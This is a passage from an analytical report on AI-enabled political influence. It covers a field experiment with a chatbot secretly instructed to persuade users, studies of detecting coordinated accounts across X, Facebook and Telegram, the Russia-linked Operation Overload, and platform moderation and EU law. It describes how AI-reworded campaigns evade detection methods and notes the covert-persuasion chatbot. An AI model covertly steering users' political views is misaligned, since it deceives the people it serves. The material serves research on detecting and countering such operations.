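The field experiment provides realistic values for part of the earlier accounting rule. Its 0.034 SD effect is an average over everyone who used the chatbot, including those who never saw the message, so it already accounts for both how many users were exposed and how much exposure changed their views. Multiplying it by the share of people who use the manipulated chatbot gives the average shift across a whole society. That shift would be 0.004 SD if 12% of people used the chatbot, 0.020 SD if 60% did, and 0.034 SD if everyone did.

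Under these conditions, even a monopoly would gain little from subtle persuasion on one subject, and competition between chatbots would reduce that small effect further. A single AI's influence may be limited less by its skill than by how seldom people give it their attention on political subjects.

Participants' other sources may also have limited the effect, but the study cannot show this because the researchers neither varied nor reported how many other sources people used. UBI is also a poor topic for detecting such protection. Politicians rarely discuss it, so participants probably heard little elsewhere that contradicted the chatbot. Scarce attention is therefore a likelier explanation than rebuttal by rival sources.

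Another experiment provides better evidence that rebuttals can work. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had AI models argue for or against conspiracy theories that people were unsure about. The models could raise belief as well as lower it, but later corrections reversed the increase. Participants misled by an AI also wrote much the same mock social media posts as they would have otherwise, which suggests that they might not pass the falsehood on. Outside an experiment, though, a correction has to reach the people who need it, and people who have not noticed a chatbot's bias have no reason to look for a correction.

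Rival chatbots could also protect people by giving dissatisfied users an alternative. If users' lower willingness to keep using the manipulated chatbot led them to leave, a company with competitors would lose much more business than a monopolist. In the experiment, users of the manipulated chatbot sent about as many messages as the others, but they were being paid to stay in the study.

To test plurality directly, researchers could randomly give some participants a second chatbot, with either no hidden instruction or the opposite instruction, and see whether the first chatbot's effect shrinks. They would need a subject that people discuss often, since an effect of 0.034 SD is so small that any reduction would be hard to detect.

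The shortage of openings for persuasion also applies mainly to chatbots, which usually wait for the user to choose the subject. An operator of social media accounts can choose the subject and the timing, and the platform may show the posts to people who never asked about the subject.

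## Coordinated accounts on X, Facebook and Telegram in 2024

A coordinated campaign is a set of accounts or sites that work together while posing as independent, often to create a synthetic consensus. Similar behavior may reveal that one operator runs the accounts. A company can compare posts and check private records such as login addresses for accounts on its own platform, but no company can do this for a whole campaign spread over several platforms. No shared identifier connects a Telegram channel to an X account, so even a researcher who has the public posts from both can't look up whether the same person runs them.

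The companies also define the problem differently, so a campaign could fall under one company's definition but not another's. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 125 papers, compares these definitions. Meta's 2019 definition requires fake accounts to be central to an operation. Twitter's 2018 definition covered only manipulation that it could reliably attribute to a government or state-linked actor. Reddit's definition covers spam and vote manipulation but does not mention coordination.

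Users of different platforms link to the same websites. *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity* (Cinus, Luceri and Minici, 2024) used those links to search for campaigns on X, Facebook and Telegram before the 2024 US presidential election.

### From shared links to groups of accounts

Cinus and colleagues collected 6.0 million public posts from X, 4.3 million from Telegram and 46,310 from Facebook. The posts were from May and June 2024 and contained election keywords. The researchers expanded shortened links and excluded accounts that had shared fewer than ten different links. They also excluded the most common links and those that appeared fewer than five times.

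Each remaining account's profile is a list of the links it shared, in which a rare link has more weight than a popular one. The researchers then scored the similarity of each pair of profiles:

similarity = sum of the products of matching weights ÷ (length of one profile × length of the other)

The length of a profile is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. In this invented example, a popular news story has a weight of 1 and each obscure article has a weight of 3.

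| Link | Telegram channel | X account | Facebook page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular news story | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Obscure article A | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Obscure article B | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Obscure article C | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Telegram channel and X account: (9 + 9) ÷ (√19 × √18) ≈ 0.97

Telegram channel and Facebook page: 1 ÷ (√19 × √10) ≈ 0.07

The X account and the Facebook page have no links in common, so they score 0. If every link had the same weight, the Telegram channel and the Facebook page would score 0.41. The weighting keeps unrelated accounts from appearing connected just because they shared one popular story.

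Cinus and colleagues compared accounts within and between platforms. They removed weaker connections and accounts with low centrality, a score that is high for accounts resembling many well-connected others. They raised both cut-offs until density, the share of possible pairs of accounts that are connected, rose sharply in the least dense remaining group. On Telegram, it jumped from 0.18 to 0.87 when only the top 1% on each measure remained. On Facebook, they chose much looser cut-offs, near the middle of each range.

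This procedure finds accounts that share unusually similar links, but it does not test whether a group of such accounts could arise by chance. Cinus and colleagues leave that test to future work.

They also compared the meaning of posts, using a model that turns each text into a list of numbers. They only compared posts from the same platform, because Telegram messages differ too much in length and style from posts on X or Facebook.

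### What the flagged accounts shared

| | Telegram | X | Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts, channels or pages in the data | 15,537 | 178,379 | 6,137 |
| Flagged for similar links within the platform | 33 | 19 | at most 9 |
| Flagged for similar text within the platform | 57 | 221 | 16 |
| All flagged, including by links across platforms | 233 | 764 | 25 |

At least 143 of the Telegram channels and 524 of the X accounts must have been found by comparing platforms, since the searches within each platform do not account for them. A company using the same method on only its own data would have missed them. The flagged Facebook accounts had few connections to the other platforms.

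The flagged accounts on X and Telegram mostly promoted right-wing sites. The combined network linked 23,513 times to *The Gateway Pundit*, a far-right site with a very low factual rating. But the site is popular, and its daily readers will often share the same articles without coordinating. On Telegram, 1.66% of posts by channels flagged for similar text contained a term associated with the QAnon conspiracy theory, compared with 0.12% of posts by other channels.

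Cinus and colleagues also report that the networks systematically promoted Russian-affiliated media on Telegram and X. The evidence is much stronger for Telegram, where the 33 channels flagged for posting similar links shared 1,941 links to the state broadcaster RT and 2,117 to its video service, Ruptly. For the combined network, they also list 2,117 links to Ruptly, plus 19 to five other Russian state-affiliated sites. If both Ruptly figures count the same posts, accounts on X contributed at most 19 of the links listed for the combined network.

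On Telegram, about 1% of the channels posted nearly half of all links to these outlets, and none of those channels belonged to a media organisation. This does not show that the channels were coordinated, since people who like RT's coverage can link to it often without instructions from Moscow.

The counts probably leave out most coordinated accounts. In a test on 26 known operations, the method found only about 10% of the operations' accounts, though over 90% of the accounts it flagged belonged to an operation. If coordinated accounts are rarer in ordinary election discussion than in the test data, a larger share of the accounts it flags will not belong to an operation.

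### A network of copied websites

A companion study, *Uncovering coordinated cross-platform information operations* (Minici, Cinus and colleagues, 2024), found clearer signs of deception. It compared the links in 17.8 million posts on X from May to July 2024 and found 34 accounts with very similar links in May and six more in June and July. Fifteen of the first 34 had the same sentence in their profiles, including the misspelling "clik". The network promoted six imitation news sites, four of which had identical content. It also promoted a YouTube channel whose logo appeared on the copied sites.

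The similarity scores only identified which accounts to check. People then found the evidence of deception by reading the profiles and visiting the websites. AI had a small part in the campaign. Four accounts posted AI-generated images, including flattering ones of Donald Trump and mocking ones of Joe Biden. The study reports no AI-written posts.

By 25 October 2024, X had suspended about 25% of the accounts. The imitation sites had gone offline, but the YouTube channel was still active.

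By 1 July, more than 500 accounts on X had shared links to the sites. Minici and colleagues interpret this as the campaign gaining momentum among ordinary users. It could also mean that they had found only a fraction of the campaign. Posts linking to the sites averaged 5,600 a day before falling to about 1,000. The higher figure is roughly ten a day for each account, which is more often than most casual readers would share an unknown news site.

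Engagement figures have a similar weakness. In the three-platform study, the median post by a flagged Telegram channel had an engagement score of 297, while more than half of other channels' posts had none. But Telegram scores include views, so the flagged channels may have scored higher mostly because they had more subscribers. On Facebook, the median was 317 for flagged accounts and 89 for others, but the flagged accounts could have raised their scores by liking each other's posts.

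Likes and views don't measure persuasion, because readers may already agree with a post or may dislike it. Neither study surveyed readers or compared them with similar people who had not seen the posts. The studies therefore provide clues about exposure but no estimate of the effect on a person who saw the posts.

### Fans, activists and allied media

All 16 Facebook accounts that Cinus and colleagues flagged for similar text belonged to The Young Turks, a left-leaning media network. Pages run by the same network would be expected to repeat material. On X, the most distinctive topic among accounts with similar text was support for the presidential candidate Robert F. Kennedy Jr., which could reflect a hidden campaign or enthusiastic volunteers.

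*Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) treats coordination, inauthenticity and harm as separate properties. Activists who agree to post together are coordinated but authentic, and a person with a single fake account is inauthentic without coordinating with anyone. The paper reports that researchers have become good at finding coordination but have had only limited success in telling whether it is authentic or harmful.

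Coordination is also hard to establish among fans. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026), a study of toxic behaviour among fans of romance video games, narrowed 1,375 clusters to 191 candidates. It describes even these only as "potential coordination", because public posts don't reveal what people intended.

Groups of accounts can look coordinated without any agreement between them. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä, 2026) used the same 26 known operations to study when a method can distinguish a campaign from coincidence. It found unusually dense groups in nearly all the data, whether or not those groups were the operation. Under one definition of chance, its theory classed ten cases as impossible to detect. A search for the densest group still produced a statistically significant result in all ten, but only one of those groups contained clearly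 more of the operation's accounts than a random selection would. This weakens the 2024 method's main assumption, that density is a sign of coordination.

Ease of detection also depends on how chance is defined. If the definition allows only for the period when each account was active, detection should be easy in 81% of cases. If it also allows for many people reacting to the same viral post, the figure falls to 36%. Iannucci and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Pantè and colleagues in which apparent coordination between different states' operations was no longer statistically supported once the researchers included ordinary accounts for comparison.

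Their mathematics can be extended to show what dividing the data costs. Suppose a campaign has *k* accounts among *n*, and its signal is the average amount by which pairs of its accounts are more synchronised than chance predicts, measured in standard deviations. For a relatively small campaign, the better of two standard fast tests needs:

signal > √*n* ÷ (*k* − 1)

With 100 campaign accounts among 10,000, the signal must exceed 100 ÷ 99, or about 1.0, for this method to find them. If the operator splits the 100 accounts equally across four platforms with 2,500 accounts each, every company must find 25 accounts in its own data, and the signal must exceed 50 ÷ 24, or about 2.1. The campaign would have to be about twice as synchronised before any one company could find it this way. Pooling the data would remove that disadvantage only if accounts were as easy to compare across platforms as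 within one.

### When AI rewords the posts

Rewording posts does not affect methods that compare links, but an operator can also leave out the links. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) tested which methods would still work by inserting AI-written campaigns into real messages from up to 195 Telegram channels about the conflicts involving Israel, Gaza and Iran. Each campaign had five to 20 invented channels, which hid their fictional claims among ordinary posts. The table shows how well each method ranked campaign channels above real ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

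| What the method looks for | Score against an easy target | What the operator changes | Score after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 | AI rewords every post | 0.36–0.53 |
| Posts at the same time | 0.95–0.97 | Spreads posts over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
| The same links | 1.00 | Leaves out links | No better than guessing |
| Similar meaning | 1.00 | Makes one vague claim a day instead of four | 0.87–0.94 |

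Searching for copied text therefore misses AI rewording, but searching for similar meaning worked even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. The 2024 study also compared text by meaning, but it required a similarity of 0.95, compared with 0.85 in the newer test, so its method would probably miss looser rewording.

Operators best avoided detection by posting less. Even with detection scores of 0.87 to 0.94, on average at most one of the ten most suspicious channels belonged to a campaign that had cut its posting. An operator who hides this way gives up three-quarters of the campaign's posts, but could make up the volume with cheap AI accounts on other platforms.

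Detecting quiet campaigns also meant wrongly flagging more real channels. At a setting that found 80% of the campaign channels in the hardest case, the method also flagged 17% of real ones. It flagged about 30% of "alternative geopolitics" channels, 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the eight Israeli ones. Channels that relay the same sources naturally resemble each other, so a platform that acted on these results would penalise some political communities much more than others.

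Coordinated campaigns could become harder to detect as more people write with AI. In a simulation where a language model wrote for every channel, Antonakaki and Ioannidis found that ordinary channels resembled each other about 40 times as strongly as in the real data, and none of the methods could reliably pick out the campaign. Real people using different models would presumably sound less alike than the simulated channels.

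The campaigns researchers have found are often less careful than these. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) found coordinated accounts that still relied on mass retweeting and copied text. This may partly reflect the detection methods, which would be less likely to catch a campaign that avoided both. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) cites research in which coordinated accounts varied their posting times and imitated the language of real communities.

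Newer methods therefore look beyond the text. *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (2026) reports a modest but consistent improvement from checking which apps accounts use to post. *Beyond Content* (Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu, 2026) studied the order in which 12,064 Reddit users opened threads, commented and replied. Its data included 99 troll accounts linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency. On a measure that penalises both missed trolls and false alarms, methods based on behaviour scored 94.9%, compared with 91.2% for those based on text. With only three actions per user, the best behavioural method scored 91.4%, compared with 74.2% for text, largely because the trolls tended to open new threads while ordinary newcomers replied to existing ones.

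Those accounts date from 2015 to 2018. An operator could tell AI agents to reply more and open fewer threads, so the advantage may not last. The method also classifies each account separately, so it is useful to a company that sees only part of a campaign, but it does not show which accounts belong together.

### Who can still compare platforms

Researchers could not easily repeat the three-platform study today. Twitter withdrew free research access in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, the source of the study's Facebook data, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Telegram still lets outsiders collect messages from public channels in bulk, and Antonakaki and Ioannidis obtained more than a million this way. But Telegram moderates little and publishes no data on removals, so researchers who find a campaign there have no list of confirmed cases to check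 it against.

European law has begun to reopen researchers' access to platform data. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU to provide data to researchers. The European Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to the list of very large services in August 2026 (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). X has been slower to comply. According to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026), the Commission accepted X's plan for transparency and researcher access on 16 July 2026 and gave the company six months to carry it out.

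In *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, Bruns (2026) reports that the researcher Katrin Weller, speaking at a conference, described Article 40 as helpful but not a perfect solution. One limit is that the rule covers only services above a certain size. An operator can put some accounts on a smaller service, and researchers would then miss part of the campaign again.

Nextgov/FCW's *Inside America's next information war* reports that the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA largely stopped coordinating removals with platforms around mid-2023, partly because of lawsuits alleging censorship. In 2025 the government cut back and reorganised the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which tracked foreign campaigns, though officials say its core work continues. Private firms are taking on more of the monitoring. They can combine data from several platforms, but they work for clients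 and may have no reason to publish what they find.

Platforms and investigators can improve how they share evidence without first proving who is behind a campaign. *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation* (Scala, 2026) builds on a practice of the French agency VIGINUM and the EU's diplomatic service, which group related accounts, websites and tactics into an "information manipulation set". Analysts separately record how confident they are that the pieces belong together and how much harm the campaign could do. They also list innocent explanations, such as activism, and revise the set as evidence arrives. In the 2024 case, such a set could have linked the X accounts, the copied websites and the YouTube channel, and given YouTube a reason to investigate the channel.

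## Operation Overload on X, TikTok and Bluesky

Operation Overload's operators post many of the same fake videos on several platforms, which helps show how much a platform's own moderation matters. The networks that researchers found through shared links are a poor test of this because they used different accounts and material on each platform. The Russia-aligned campaign, which researchers also call Matryoshka or Storm-1679, has been active since 2023. Researchers at Clemson University link its recent work to the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company under American, British and EU sanctions.

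### Fake news clips with cloned voices

A typical Overload video looks like a short news report. The operators add the logo of a broadcaster such as the BBC or Deutsche Welle to real footage, and often use AI to copy the speaker's voice. In February 2025, for example, they took a University of Montpellier video in which the lecturer Isabelle Bourdon talked about winning a prize. In their version, she urged Germans to riot and vote for the far-right party AfD.

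The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a non-profit that studies extremism and disinformation, examined 135 pieces that the campaign posted on X in the first three months of 2025. According to ISD's *Stolen voices* (2025), the pieces imitated more than 80 organisations, and about 40% of the videos combined real footage with AI-generated speech. The operators copied academics' voices about four times as often as those of people in other sectors. ISD suggests this is because academics have authority but few viewers know what they sound like.

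CheckFirst's *Operation Overload*, which summarises research by the Finnish company and the London non-profit Reset Tech, counts nearly 600 pieces of false content since September 2024. Gilbert's *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools* puts the exact figure at 587 in eight months, compared with 230 in the year to June 2024. The monthly average rose from about 19 to 73. The researchers attribute the increase to free, publicly available AI tools, although they may also have become better at finding the campaign's content.

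Telegram is the campaign's distribution hub, with more than 600 channels sharing its content. On X, the operators hire networks of automated accounts to repost it. Researchers first reported the campaign's presence on Bluesky in December 2024, according to FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, and on TikTok in May 2025.

### The same campaign under three moderators

X removed only about 20% of the Operation Overload posts that ISD sampled in the first quarter of 2025. For the second quarter, ISD's *Operation Overload’s underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* (2025) reports that X removed 73%, while TikTok and Bluesky each removed over 90%. ISD found no notable engagement from real users with the posts that remained. On Bluesky, where ISD detected no automated accounts boosting the campaign, posts averaged less than one like.

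The change on X within three months was larger than the gap between X and the other two platforms. ISD suggests that platforms had become more aware of the campaign, or that its methods were obvious enough to set off automatic filters. Either way, users' protection depended heavily on what one company was doing at the time.

TikTok can also have a high removal rate and still respond slowly, because a video it deletes after the audience has seen it still counts toward the 90%. CheckFirst and Reset Tech found 13 TikTok accounts whose videos had 3 million views, about 230,000 per account, before TikTok made them less visible. Some of those views may be fake, since ISD found TikTok accounts in the campaign with more likes than views, a sign that automated accounts had supplied the likes. But even if nine-tenths of the views were fake, 300,000 would be real.

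The platforms ranked differently in a separate test. For *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (2026), Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts bought likes, comments, shares and followers from commercial sellers in late 2025, then checked five weeks later which of the accounts supplying them still existed.

| Share removed | X | TikTok | Bluesky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overload posts, January–March 2025 (ISD) | about 20% | not yet active | no figure |
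| Overload posts, April–June 2025 (ISD) | 73% | over 90% | over 90% |
| Accounts supplying bought engagement, late 2025 (Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues) | 82% | 4% | 55% |

TikTok removed nearly all the Overload posts but almost none of the accounts that sold engagement. This may be partly because researchers had already described Overload publicly and reported its accounts. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that TikTok acted on fake activity they reported directly but left similar activity online when they had not reported it. Bluesky deleted over half of the accounts but left all of their likes and comments.

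The test also shows that entering another platform costs little. A ready-made fake account cost about 1 euro cent on X, 7 on TikTok and 12 on Bluesky, so a thousand on Bluesky would cost about €120. Separate platforms do little to protect a society from an operator who can afford to be on all of them.

Separate moderators limit the damage when one of them performs badly. X left about 80% of the sampled posts online in early 2025, but Bluesky was free to moderate more strictly. However, X has nearly 600 million users and Bluesky about 42 million, so even perfect moderation on Bluesky would have covered less than 7% of the two platforms' combined users.

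### Who can remove an account

X and TikTok are each run by one company, which can delete an account for everybody. Bluesky and Mastodon are decentralised, and each divides the work of running the platform differently.

Mastodon consists of many servers, each with its own administrators and rules. *Navigating Decentralized Online Social Networks* (Jeong, Ng and colleagues, 2025) compares this to email, because people on different servers can talk to each other but no server controls the whole system. A server's administrators can delete a propaganda account opened there, but administrators elsewhere can only block the account, or its whole server, for their own users.

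Bluesky divides the work by task. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, describe five parts:

- A personal data server stores a user's posts, likes and other activity.
- A relay collects new activity from all the servers into one public stream.
- Labelers read the stream and attach labels to posts or accounts, such as "spam" or an instruction to take something down.
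- Feed generators choose posts from the stream for users to read.
- The "App View" puts everything together for the user and hides or marks what the labels indicate.

Anyone can run a labeler or a feed generator, and people can keep their accounts on servers that the company does not own.

| Platform | Who can delete the account where it is stored | Who else can hide it, and from whom |
|---|---|---|
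| X or TikTok | The company | Nobody, apart from users who block it for themselves |
| Mastodon | The administrator of the account's server | Other administrators, from users of their own servers |
| Bluesky | Whoever runs the account's data server, often the Bluesky company | The company, from people using its app; independent labelers, from their subscribers |

In practice, one company does most of the moderation that Bluesky users experience. Its labeler applies to every user by default, while users have to find and subscribe to independent labelers. The company also runs labelers for countries such as Germany and Brazil to meet legal demands, and users there cannot change the settings. It hosts the most accounts, and new users usually join through it.

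In its transparency report for 2025, Bluesky (2026) describes thousands of data servers, most of them run by others. One server may hold a single person's account while another holds millions, so the count does not show how widely accounts are distributed. Bluesky's removal of over 90% of the sampled Overload posts is therefore mainly evidence about moderation by a small company with central control, and provides little evidence about whether decentralised moderation works.

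Bluesky's design still makes abuse of that control easier to detect and escape than it would be on X. The company's labels are public, so Singh and colleagues could audit them. Someone who objected to the company's decisions could build another app that reads the same posts and ignores its labels, but few users would benefit without switching to that app.

The audit found that the labeler was usually right about the posts it marked but missed many others. Human reviewers agreed with 83.7% of its labels in a sample of 1,000. In another 1,000 posts chosen at random, it had marked only 22% of those the reviewers considered harmful. Most labels are for sexual material and others are for insults and threats, so these figures don't measure how well Bluesky finds fake news videos. The company says it identifies influence campaigns mainly by how accounts behave and connect to each other.

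### Borrowed names and stolen accounts

A new network is vulnerable to impersonation because many well-known people have not joined it yet, and even good moderation cannot easily fix this. In *Operation Overload*, Fecher, Warren and colleagues (2026) followed the campaign on Bluesky in January and February 2025, around the German federal election. Its operators took the identities of moderately well-known X users who had no Bluesky account, from political candidates to university staff, and used them to promote right-wing German politics.

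heise online's *Russian disinformation campaigns discover Bluesky* explains how the operators made such profiles convincing. They copied a real person's profile and posts from X, then inserted false posts between the copied ones. Someone who looked through the account would find mostly authentic material. There would be no genuine Bluesky account to compare it with, and the real person might never see the copy or report it.

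Copying accounts was common on Bluesky even without a political motive. Indicator's *44% of the top 100 Bluesky accounts have a duplicate* studied the most-followed accounts of named people. Most of the duplicates seemed to be low-effort attempts to attract followers, and the typical one had only 90 followers. ABC News' *Bluesky finds with growth comes growing pains — and bots* reports that Bluesky had removed about two-thirds of the duplicates two weeks later.

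Bluesky has since introduced verification badges, which the company and selected organisations can give to authentic accounts. By the end of 2025, 4,327 accounts had one, about one in 10,000. More than 309,000 accounts used their owner's web address as a username, which also helps to show who runs them. Neither method protects people who have no account. With so few badges in use, readers also have little reason to distrust an account without one.

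In April 2026, the operators began taking over real accounts. The Star's *Bluesky says Kremlin is hacking its platform to spread propaganda* describes a Colorado economist whose account posted a fake news report that blamed police shortages in France on the country's support for Ukraine. He learned of it from a reporter. A political journalist in Baltimore was on holiday when Bluesky suspended her account for a similar video. Other victims included a Texas pollster, an anime artist and a Hollywood filmmaker.

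A stolen account has a real history and real followers, so it lacks many of the signs that expose a fake. Arab News' *Bluesky accounts hijacked in pro-Russia propaganda campaign* (2026) quotes Bluesky's safety team as saying that nobody had broken into the company's systems. The attackers had probably used passwords leaked from other services, and most of the accounts were old and dormant. Clemson's Darren Linvill had tracked about 200 but thought the real number was much higher.

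Fragmentation may contribute to this problem, because people who try several networks and settle on one leave unused accounts on the others, perhaps with a password they also use elsewhere. But no study has compared hijacking on new and established networks, and the same campaign has also used hijacked accounts on X. The X accounts were usually obscure, according to ISD's Joseph Bodnar, whereas the Bluesky accounts belonged to people with some standing in their fields.

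Bluesky removed 3,619 accounts for suspected influence operations in 2025 and another 4,907 in 2026 by late May. These totals cover every campaign the company identified. It linked most of the 2025 accounts to foreign state-aligned actors, including some probably working from Russia. Removals rose from about 300 a month in 2025 to about 1,000 a month in 2026, which could reflect more attacks, better detection or both. Bluesky expanded its monitoring in 2025 and hired an analyst for this work.

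Posts from the hijacking campaign averaged 50 views before Bluesky took them down. The company removed perhaps 2,000 of them, which would make about 100,000 views in total. That is a small audience for the effort involved, even if the stolen names made the posts more credible.

### Mastodon's unattended servers

A different pro-Russian network operates on Mastodon, where moderation really is divided between servers. IFTAS, a non-profit that supports volunteer moderators, began tracking it in September 2025 and thinks it may belong to the "Pravda" operation, which copies articles across hundreds of websites. IFTAS's *Coordinated Pro-Russian Propaganda Network Targeting ActivityPub and ATProto Services* (2025) describes accounts spread over many servers, some of them posing as the BBC or Euronews.

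The operators register accounts with disposable email addresses and leave each one silent, usually for up to a week. The account then follows a "bridge", a service that copies posts from one network to another, so its posts also appear on Bluesky. Readers there see what look like several independent sources.

IFTAS counted 571 of these accounts by 25 October 2025, more than 1,400 by mid-January and 2,500 by 17 April 2026. Asked how a decentralised system would respond to such attacks, it answered "Not very well." It told a reader that about 40% of the known accounts were still online, and that only about 5% of servers had blocked the unmanaged servers where many of them were registered. On some of those unmanaged servers, nobody was removing anything. IFTAS stopped reporting accounts one by one because recording each and contacting its server's administrator took too long.

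The figure of 5% may exaggerate the danger. Jeong and colleagues explain that Mastodon sends a post mainly to servers where somebody follows its author or takes part in the conversation. A server that has blocked nothing may therefore still receive little of the propaganda. The operators try to get around this by having their accounts follow one another and popular local users. The number of accounts indicates how much the operators can publish, but IFTAS gives no figures for views or replies, so it is unclear how many people they reach.

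Bluesky can hide the copied posts in its own app, but it cannot delete the originals. Investigators noticed identical usernames and posting times more easily in Bluesky's central stream than on the scattered Mastodon servers. IFTAS now publishes a list of unmanaged servers that administrators can block. If enough small moderation teams use the list, they can share the work of detection without giving anyone control over the whole network.

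### The 45-million-user threshold

The EU's Digital Services Act places several duties, including giving researchers data, only on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population.

| Duty under the Act | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Let people report illegal content, and give users reasons for removing their posts | Every service that stores users' posts |
| Handle complaints, give priority to reports from approved experts, and publish moderation figures | Platforms, except firms with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets |
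| Assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate; pay for independent audits; offer a feed not based on profiling; keep an archive of advertisements; give approved researchers data | Very large services only |

The risk assessment is the duty most relevant to Operation Overload because it explicitly covers deliberate manipulation through fake accounts and automation, even when the content is legal. Smaller services have duties that mostly concern illegal content and fair treatment of users. A false video about a politician may break no law, so a smaller service has no general duty to look for the campaign behind it.

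Bluesky has about 42 million users worldwide, so it cannot have 45 million in the EU. Mastodon had about 15 million registered accounts in 2024, spread across separately run servers. Many of those servers are small enough to be exempt from the middle group of duties as well.

CheckFirst argued in 2025 that X's weak enforcement risked breaking the Act. In the second quarter, Bluesky removed a larger share of Overload's posts than X did, although Bluesky has no duty to reduce such risks. TikTok, which has that duty, removed over 90%. Three platforms are too few to show what difference the law makes, and legal pressure may have contributed to the improvement on X.

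The threshold may matter more for what outsiders know about small platforms. Science Feedback's *SIMODS Report 2* (2026) measured misinformation in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain using about 3.3 million posts from October 2025. It covered six very large platforms, including X and TikTok, but neither Bluesky nor Mastodon. Researchers can collect Bluesky's public stream without using the Act. But the stream shows posts and likes, not views, so they had to rely on the company to learn that the hijackers' posts averaged 50 views.

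### Does low engagement mean failure?

Of the 135 pieces in ISD's first sample, 134 attracted little attention from real users. The exception was a video with the logo of the television channel E! News. It falsely claimed that the US Agency for International Development (USAID) had paid Angelina Jolie, Ben Stiller and other actors to visit Ukraine and make President Zelensky more popular. It had more than 4.2 million views on X.

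Oremus and Jiménez (2025), in *A Russian fake news ring was struggling. Then it targeted USAID*, trace how the video spread. The operators first got it to pro-Russian influencers with real followers. On 5 February 2025, an anonymous right-leaning account with more than 700,000 followers posted it, and Elon Musk then reposted it to his 220 million followers. Volunteers in X's Community Notes programme noted that E! News and Stiller had called it false, but the video was still online three months later.

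Bodnar called the campaign a numbers game in which one success in 100 is a win. A single success is too little evidence to estimate how often a piece goes viral, and the data are compatible with rates from about 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 25. If each piece independently had a 1 in 135 chance, the probability of at least one success would be 63% with 135 pieces and 99% with 587, so cheaper production through AI would make a success almost certain. At 1 in 5,000, the probability with 587 pieces would be only about 10%. ISD found no comparable success in the following quarter.

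ISD found that extreme lies, such as invented assassination plots, seldom spread, while the USAID video was more believable and matched an argument already under way. Musk had been attacking the agency for days, and his government department was already dismantling it, so the video can't explain the decision to dismantle it. Nobody has measured whether the video changed viewers' opinions of Ukraine.

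The video reached millions because one person on X had an enormous audience. Fragmentation can limit this kind of success, because a smaller platform has fewer people to reach and may have no one that influential who wants to share the message. Bluesky's mostly left-leaning users were unlikely to welcome attacks on Ukraine, but they do respond to some foreign propaganda. CSIS, a Washington think tank, analyzed more than 9,000 Bluesky posts in *Tapping into America’s Distaste for Forever Wars* and found that divisive posts in its collection of Iranian war narratives averaged 470 likes. A campaign that suited Bluesky's audience might do far better there than Overload did.

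Overload also tries to waste fact-checkers' time. Its operators tag news organisations in posts to ask whether a video is true, and they email journalists links to their own fakes. By the time Nordot carried a report on CheckFirst's earlier findings, the operators had contacted more than 800 organisations, and fact-checkers had published over 250 articles mentioning the campaign's claims.

Gilbert reports that the operators sent up to 170,000 emails to more than 240 recipients after September 2024. CheckFirst recorded just over 700 emails in that period. Multiplying 700 emails by 240 recipients gives about 168,000, so Gilbert's figure is probably a maximum that assumes every email went to every recipient.

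A divided media system makes this tactic more effective. If 240 newsrooms each spend an hour on the same fake, they lose 240 hours, whereas one shared investigation might take a few. No one has measured how much of their time the campaign takes up or which investigations they dropped because of it, so its success at distracting journalists is as uncertain as its success at persuading the public.

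Corrections can also spread a fake's claim, whereas in the earlier accounting rule they only reduce a message's effect. If 50 people see a fake on Bluesky and 10,000 read an article debunking it, the article has spread the claim to 200 times as many people. Most of those readers are probably not misled, because they learn that the claim is false. But they may conclude that Russian propaganda is everywhere, or trust the next genuine clip from the same broadcaster less. Bodnar calls the campaign a "perception hack" because he thinks its reputation has more effect than its videos.

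ISD therefore advises journalists to report on the campaign only when it gains real attention, changes its methods or leaves enough data to help people recognise it. CheckFirst recommends explaining the whole campaign instead of debunking isolated videos. Platforms can remove a known fake without publicising it, and ISD urges them to share information so that when one platform identifies a video, the others can remove it too.

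Engagement figures from Bluesky and X also don't count people who see the campaign's posts elsewhere. According to The Star, Russian news outlets cite the posts as if they were genuine Western reports. A video that 50 people saw on Bluesky could reach a much larger audience in Russia, and Bluesky's moderators have no influence over how broadcasters there use it.

The operators have continued despite the small audiences. In summer 2026, they targeted candidates in German state and local elections, and ISD says the volume of posts already rivalled that of their campaigns around the Hungarian and Armenian elections. DW found that they posted only on weekdays, which suggests paid staff. Local elections have fewer voters to persuade and fewer reporters to rebut false accusations, so a fake could matter even if far fewer people saw it than saw the USAID video. But ISD found that the posts were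 poorly adapted to local politics, which would make them less convincing to local voters.

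## The Talarico video and AI search answers

Most of Operation Overload's fake videos got few views on social media. In October 2026 another Russia-linked group, Storm-1516, reached more viewers with a video that falsely accused a candidate for the US Senate. AI tools from Google and Microsoft then repeated the accusation when asked about it, so it could spread through companies that didn't host the video.

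### A false accusation during early voting

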